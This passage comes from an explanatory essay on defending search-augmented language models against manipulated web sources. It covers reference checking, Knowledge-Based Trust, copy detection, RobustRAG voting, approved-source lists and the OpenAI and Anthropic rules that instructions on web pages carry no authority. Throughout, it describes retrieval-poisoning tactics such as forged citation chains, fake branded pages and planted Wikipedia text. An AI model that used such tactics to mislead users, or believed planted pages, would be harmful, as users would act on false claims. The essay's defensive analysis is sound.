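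The checker starts by pairing the claim with the references attached to it. If papers are only listed at the foot of the page and not tied to particular sentences, it has nothing to check, and the list deserves little credit. The checker then looks up each paper in a bibliographic index by identifier, title and authors, because honest authors sometimes mistype references. The first paper doesn't appear under any of these, so the checker treats it as invented.

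The second paper exists, but it tested calmaroot on mice. The third is a trial with 40 people, in which cramps fell by 50% among those who took the herb and by 45% among those who took a placebo. A checker that only looks for a matching sentence would pass this paper because cramps did fall by half, but one that checks whether the paper shows that calmaroot caused the fall would reject it. The last step is to check where the trial was published, whether the journal has retracted it and who paid for it. If the company that sells calmaroot paid, the model can report that the evidence is one small trial, funded by the seller, that found little difference from placebo, without dismissing the page as a fraud.

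#### How accurate the checks are

Automated checkers are already fairly good at deciding whether a source supports a statement. In *How Well Do LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References?* (2024), Kevin Wu, James Zou and colleagues at Stanford found that GPT-4 agreed with a panel of doctors 88% of the time. Seo and colleagues used the same kind of check in their audit.

A checker that is right 88% of the time can restore much of the value a cue loses when unreliable pages copy it. In the first section's example, 80% of reliable pages and 60% of unreliable pages carried references, a likelihood ratio of only 1.33. Suppose, for illustration, that each page with references has exactly one, that the reference supports its claim on 90% of these reliable pages and 30% of these unreliable pages, and that the checker is wrong 12% of the time whether or not the reference supports the claim.

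| Treatment of references | Ratio for a page whose reference counts |
|---|---|
| Count any reference | 1.33 |
| Count references that pass the 88% checker | 3.1 |
| Count references that pass a perfect checker | 4.0 |
| 88% checker, after manipulators find better papers | 1.6 |

In the last row, manipulators respond by citing real papers that seem to support their claims, which raises their share of supporting references from 30% to 70%. The check still helps, but it loses about four-fifths of its benefit. It would keep more of that benefit if it also covered the journal and the funder, because manipulators would then need papers that are respectable as well as relevant.

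With the original 30%, a reference that fails the check has a ratio of 0.40, slightly worse than the 0.5 for having no reference. That seems right for an invented paper but harsh for an author who cited a book that the checker couldn't open. Allaham and Diakopoulos failed to retrieve 27.1% of the addresses that AI search engines had cited, so a large share of genuine references may also be uncheckable. A fair rule would treat an uncheckable reference as missing and apply the larger penalty only to references that the checker has read and found inadequate.

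#### What the checks cost

Most of the work of checking references is reading them. If a search returns five pages with ten references each, and every cited source runs to 5,000 words, checking them all means reading 250,000 words. The five passages total about 1,800 words at the average length in Wan and colleagues' tests. The model could read less by checking only the references behind sentences it plans to use. Checking three of those would still mean reading 15,000 words, about eight times the length of the passages.

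The checking also has to be a separate step, because Pradhan and Goley's models often spotted impossible statistics only when they reviewed a claim on its own. The checker must also trace each claim back to a source that the manipulator doesn't control, because a reference that leads to the manipulator's own page passes checks that the source exists and supports the claim, as happened with Stoner's championship.

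### Judging a source by its record

Another approach judges a page by how often its claims are true rather than by how it looks. Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge-Based Trust*, tried this at Google on more than two billion web pages. Sixteen programs extracted simple three-part facts, such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA". The researchers then estimated each page's accuracy, defined as the probability that a value it gives is correct.

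Nobody has a list of all the correct values, so Dong and colleagues estimated which values are true and how accurate each page is at the same time. Their model assumes that a page with accuracy A gives the true value with probability A, and gives each of n possible false values with probability (1 − A)/n. The program starts by assuming that every page has an accuracy of 0.8, works out which values are probably true, resets each page's accuracy to the average probability that its facts are true, and repeats.

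In one of their examples, four pages give Obama's nationality as the USA and two give it as Kenya. With A = 0.8 and n = 10, a page is 40 times as likely to give the true value as any particular false one, so the two extra pages favour the USA by 1,600 to 1 (40 × 40). If a manipulator adds three more pages that say Kenya, the odds become 40 to 1 in favour of Kenya, and the next round lowers the estimated accuracy of the honest pages.

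Weighting each page's vote by its record on other facts protects against this. If the five Kenya pages have been right only 30% of the time on other subjects, each of their votes multiplies the odds for Kenya by about 4.3 instead of 40, and the odds again favour the USA, by about 1,800 to 1.

The method also has to allow for errors by the extracting programs, which were far more common than errors on the pages. Dong and colleagues added a second layer to the model that estimates whether each page stated the fact attributed to it. They could also use Freebase, a large database of facts, to set each page's starting accuracy instead of assuming 0.8 for every page. Using Freebase roughly halved the error in predicting which facts were true, from 0.105 to 0.054, although Freebase also supplied many of the correct answers used for grading. An unknown site's record therefore depends partly on a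 source the developer already trusts.

#### What the scores picked out

To evaluate the scores, the researchers sampled 100 websites with accuracy above 0.9 and checked ten facts from each by hand. They judged 85 of the sites trustworthy. The other 15 failed because the sampled facts were trivial, off the site's main topic or wrongly extracted. None failed because its facts were false. Trivial facts were the main problem, as on a Hindi film site where most of the facts were that the films were in Hindi.

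Only 20 of the 85 trustworthy sites scored above 0.5 on PageRank, Google's measure of how many important pages link to a page. Conversely, 14 of 15 popular gossip sites were in the top 15% of websites by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half by accuracy. Popularity and accuracy were almost unrelated across 2,000 randomly chosen sites. These results count against the preference for popular sources that Schuster and colleagues found in language models.

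A manipulator could still earn a good record with little effort. A site that copies 95 true facts from an encyclopedia and adds five false claims about its own product has an accuracy of 0.95. The score is correct as an average, but the manipulator only needs readers to believe the five false claims. Dong and colleagues suggested filtering out trivial and off-topic facts, which would make padding harder. They also noted that some sites copy data from others, and that detecting this across billions of pages was still an unsolved problem.

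The other limit is coverage, since the programs extracted at least five facts correctly from only 119 million pages, about 6% of the total, and from 5.6 million of 26 million websites. A repair guide or a restaurant review contains few facts like a person's nationality. Language models can read such pages much better than the extraction programs of 2015, so a modern version could cover more of the web, but it would still need a way to find out later whether the claims were true.

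#### Asking a model to rate outlets

A developer could avoid building such a record by asking a language model how reliable an outlet is. Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer tested nine models this way in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings by Large Language Models*. The models' ratings had an average correlation of 0.79 with one another but 0.50 with those of human experts. The models probably agreed more with one another because they learned from similar text, so a second model's rating adds little to the first. The models also leaned liberal when rating American outlets. Larger models more often declined to rate an outlet because they lacked information about it, while smaller ones were more likely to make up a rating.

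Models also don't always act on their own ratings. Schuster and colleagues found that models sometimes favour the source they rate lower. In most comparisons the ratings and the models' choices between facts favoured the same source, but the ratings showed a stronger preference. The ratings also differed less from model to model than the choices did. A developer who collects ratings therefore needs a mechanism, such as CrAM, to make the answers follow them.

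Rating named outlets protects against an author who simply claims to be reliable, because the ratings depend on what others have written about each outlet over many years. An author can still get around them by getting a post onto a well-rated site or buying the domain of a newspaper that has closed.

### Signed pages and independent agreement

A source's rating is only as reliable as the evidence that the text came from that source. A digital signature supplies that evidence. The publisher computes a short fingerprint of the text and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the key's owner signed the text and that nobody has changed it since. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group, publishes a standard for attaching such signed records to images, video and other content.

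Signatures would stop a manipulator from putting a weak story under the BBC's logo, as Liao and Cao did in their experiment. They would also expose a copy of a retailer's website, if the software compared the signer with the real company. But a signature proves only who published a claim, so Germain could have truthfully signed his hot-dog article. Anyone can also create a key, so a valid signature from an unknown publisher is weak evidence until the publisher has built up a record with that key. And while few honest pages carry signatures, a missing one is almost no evidence against a page, just as missing references were weak evidence when only 20% of reliable pages had them.

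#### Detecting copies

Agreement between independent sources remains the best evidence for many claims, but it is hard to tell whether sources are independent. Shared mistakes are the most useful clue. In Dong and colleagues' model, two independent pages with an accuracy of 0.8 both give the true value 64% of the time, so agreement on a true fact is only weak evidence of copying. They give the same false value only 0.4% of the time, compared with 20% if one copies the other, so a shared mistake is 50 times as likely when there is copying.

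The same reasoning applies to odd details that are unlikely to appear independently on two pages, such as Germain's count of 7.5 hot dogs. Paraphrasing hides copied wording but usually leaves these details in place. Comparing pages is also much easier for a model with ten search results, which make only 45 pairs, than it was for Google with billions of pages.

Once a system has grouped the copies, it can count each group as one vote. Deng and colleagues describe RobustRAG, a method by Xiang and colleagues that has the model answer the question separately from each page and then combines the answers. No page can then influence how the model reads the others, and each has a limited effect on the result. This addresses the earlier concern about a single expert manipulator, but it requires running the model several times. A method by Weller and colleagues rewrites the question to retrieve more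 pages before voting, which makes it harder for one manipulator to supply a majority. Schuster and colleagues had a similar aim when they trained one small model to resist the influence of repetition.

Forged pages that share no wording and contain no details that could be checked elsewhere would defeat all of these defences. The three pages in Chen and colleagues' attacks imitated different kinds of source, so a voting rule would probably have counted them as three separate sources. The fact-checkers' habit of leaving the page helps here, because they look for information about the source elsewhere on the web, and a newly invented institute usually has no history.

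### Approved sources

A search system can also retrieve pages only from a list of approved sites. This works well when the list is short and easy to justify. For example, a bank's login page should come from the bank, and a drug's dosage can come from a regulator. On such subjects, a manipulator whose site isn't on the list can't get it retrieved by making it look more polished.

Limiting a system to a list of official institutions and research would remove about 74% of the citations in Seo and colleagues' audit. Many questions on subjects such as cooking or programming have no official answer. Zhang and colleagues found the same trade-off when they removed user-generated content.

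Manipulators would respond by getting their text onto listed sites. Stoner needed one paragraph on Wikipedia, and a press-release service can place text on a news site. The list therefore replaces judging pages with judging which sites belong and how carefully each one controls what appears there. A list of sites with professional editors would be harder to exploit this way than a list of well-known sites.

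### Reporting the disagreement

Wan and colleagues suggest summarising both sides, which would suit the aspartame question. A user who hears about both the cancer study and the regulators' approval learns more than from a "yes" or "no", and the model doesn't have to choose which passage to rely on.

Models rarely present both sides of a disagreement between sources unprompted. Most of Schuster and colleagues' models picked a side even when they could decline. Instructions or training could change that, but manipulators would quickly find a weakness in the policy. To cast doubt on a well-established fact, they would only have to publish a page that counts as a side, without persuading the model that it is right. If nine good sources contradict one forged page, an answer that presents "both views" gives the forgery far more influence than a vote among the sources would.

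An answer can avoid presenting a disagreement as an even split by describing the sources along with their claims. For example, it can say that nine medical bodies advise against a treatment and that the company selling it recommends it. This is more honest and lets users apply their own judgement, but the model still chooses which facts about the sources to mention, which in effect weights them. Describing the sources also makes the answer longer, and someone who asks for a shop's opening hours wants one answer, even if an old directory lists different hours.

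### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions by who gives them: OpenAI first, then the developer who builds a product on the model, then the user. Search results and other tool outputs have no authority by default, so the model should treat an instruction on a web page as information. OpenAI adds that a coding assistant may reasonably follow a project's own instruction file, but that "a random web page should not be trusted at all".

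That sentence comes from a passage about whether to follow commands in a web page, though on its own it reads like a rule to disbelieve the web. A page that states that GlucoBalance Pro lowers blood sugar gives no command. This distinction fits the results of Chen and colleagues, whose hidden instructions almost never worked but whose chains of forged citations often did. Developers have a clear rule against obeying pages and have apparently trained their models to follow it, but it is harder to write a rule for deciding what to believe.

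In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic makes the same point about instructions but also asks Claude to judge content by its source. Claude may trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence that it is faulty, and should show "appropriate skepticism toward content from low-quality or unreliable websites". Anthropic doesn't explain there how Claude should recognise such a website, which is difficult when reliability cues are easy to fake.

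Anthropic also asks for calibrated confidence based on evidence and sound reasoning, even where this conflicts with official scientific or government bodies. A strict preference for official labels, like the one Schuster and colleagues measured in other companies' models, would go against this guidance. Anthropic treats deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy as a form of dishonesty. A model that follows the guidance can report a real disagreement but shouldn't use "sources differ" to avoid a conclusion that the evidence supports.

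OpenAI's position on steering users bears on the same choice. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* summarises a principle called "Seek the truth together", which says models should help users make their own decisions and avoid pushing an agenda. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI revised the Spec in August 2026 to clarify how models should handle false or unsupported premises. That would apply to a user who asks which technology journalist won the South Dakota hot-dog contest. It helps less when someone asks an ordinary question and gets a false page in reply.

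All of this describes what the companies want. OpenAI acknowledges in the Spec that its released models don't yet fully behave as it describes.

### Honest sources without credentials

Every defence that rewards a mark of reliability also penalises honest people who lack it. A mechanic who cites nobody scores poorly whether a rule counts references or checks them, because there are none to check. A village clinic that publishes accurate advice in awkward English on a plain page scores poorly under rules that reward fluent writing or good design. Approved lists exclude both, and CrAM would suppress either one whenever it had the lowest score in the set of documents.

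Software that treats fluent English as a good sign, or awkward English as a bad one, would be especially unfair to writers with limited English. AI-text detectors have made a related mistake. Weixin Liang and colleagues reported in 2023 that seven of them wrongly flagged an average of 61% of English essays by non-native speakers. The detectors have changed since then, but writers with limited English now risk looking unprofessional if they publish imperfect prose, or looking like a content farm if they have a language model polish it.

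If a few models answer most questions and share the same preferences, the same sources will lose out across all of them. Human readers' tastes vary, so a plain website that puts off one visitor may appeal to another. A crude measure can also miss a lot of good material. In Google's study, 65 of the 85 trustworthy sites in the sample had a PageRank of 0.5 or less.

The reply is that users have more at stake than publishers. Losing some visits does a site modest harm, while someone who takes a useless supplement instead of insulin may die. Giving every page equal weight benefits whoever publishes most, which is more likely to be a company with a language model than a village clinic. On this view, equal weighting is also unfair to honest amateurs, because forgeries crowd them out.

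How far the reply holds depends on the stakes of the question. If acting on a false page does as much harm as acting on a true one does good, the model should rely on any page that is more than 50% likely to be reliable. In the example with 60% copying, pages with references are 57% likely to be reliable and pages without them 33%, so the model would accept the first kind and reject the second, including the honest pages in it. If a false page does ten times as much harm as a true one does good, the threshold rises to about 91%. Neither kind of page reaches it, so the model needs better evidence for both, and the references hardly matter.

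The penalty is therefore most unfair on everyday questions, where the argument about serious harm is weakest. A developer could use a smaller penalty there and let the answer name its source, for instance "a mechanic's blog, which gives no references, recommends". On dangerous questions, the model can look for the extra evidence outside the page, by checking whether the mechanic's torque settings match the manufacturer's manual or the clinic's advice matches a national guideline. These checks help an honest source with no money or credentials as much as a famous one, provided the model searches in the languages that the source and its neighbours use.
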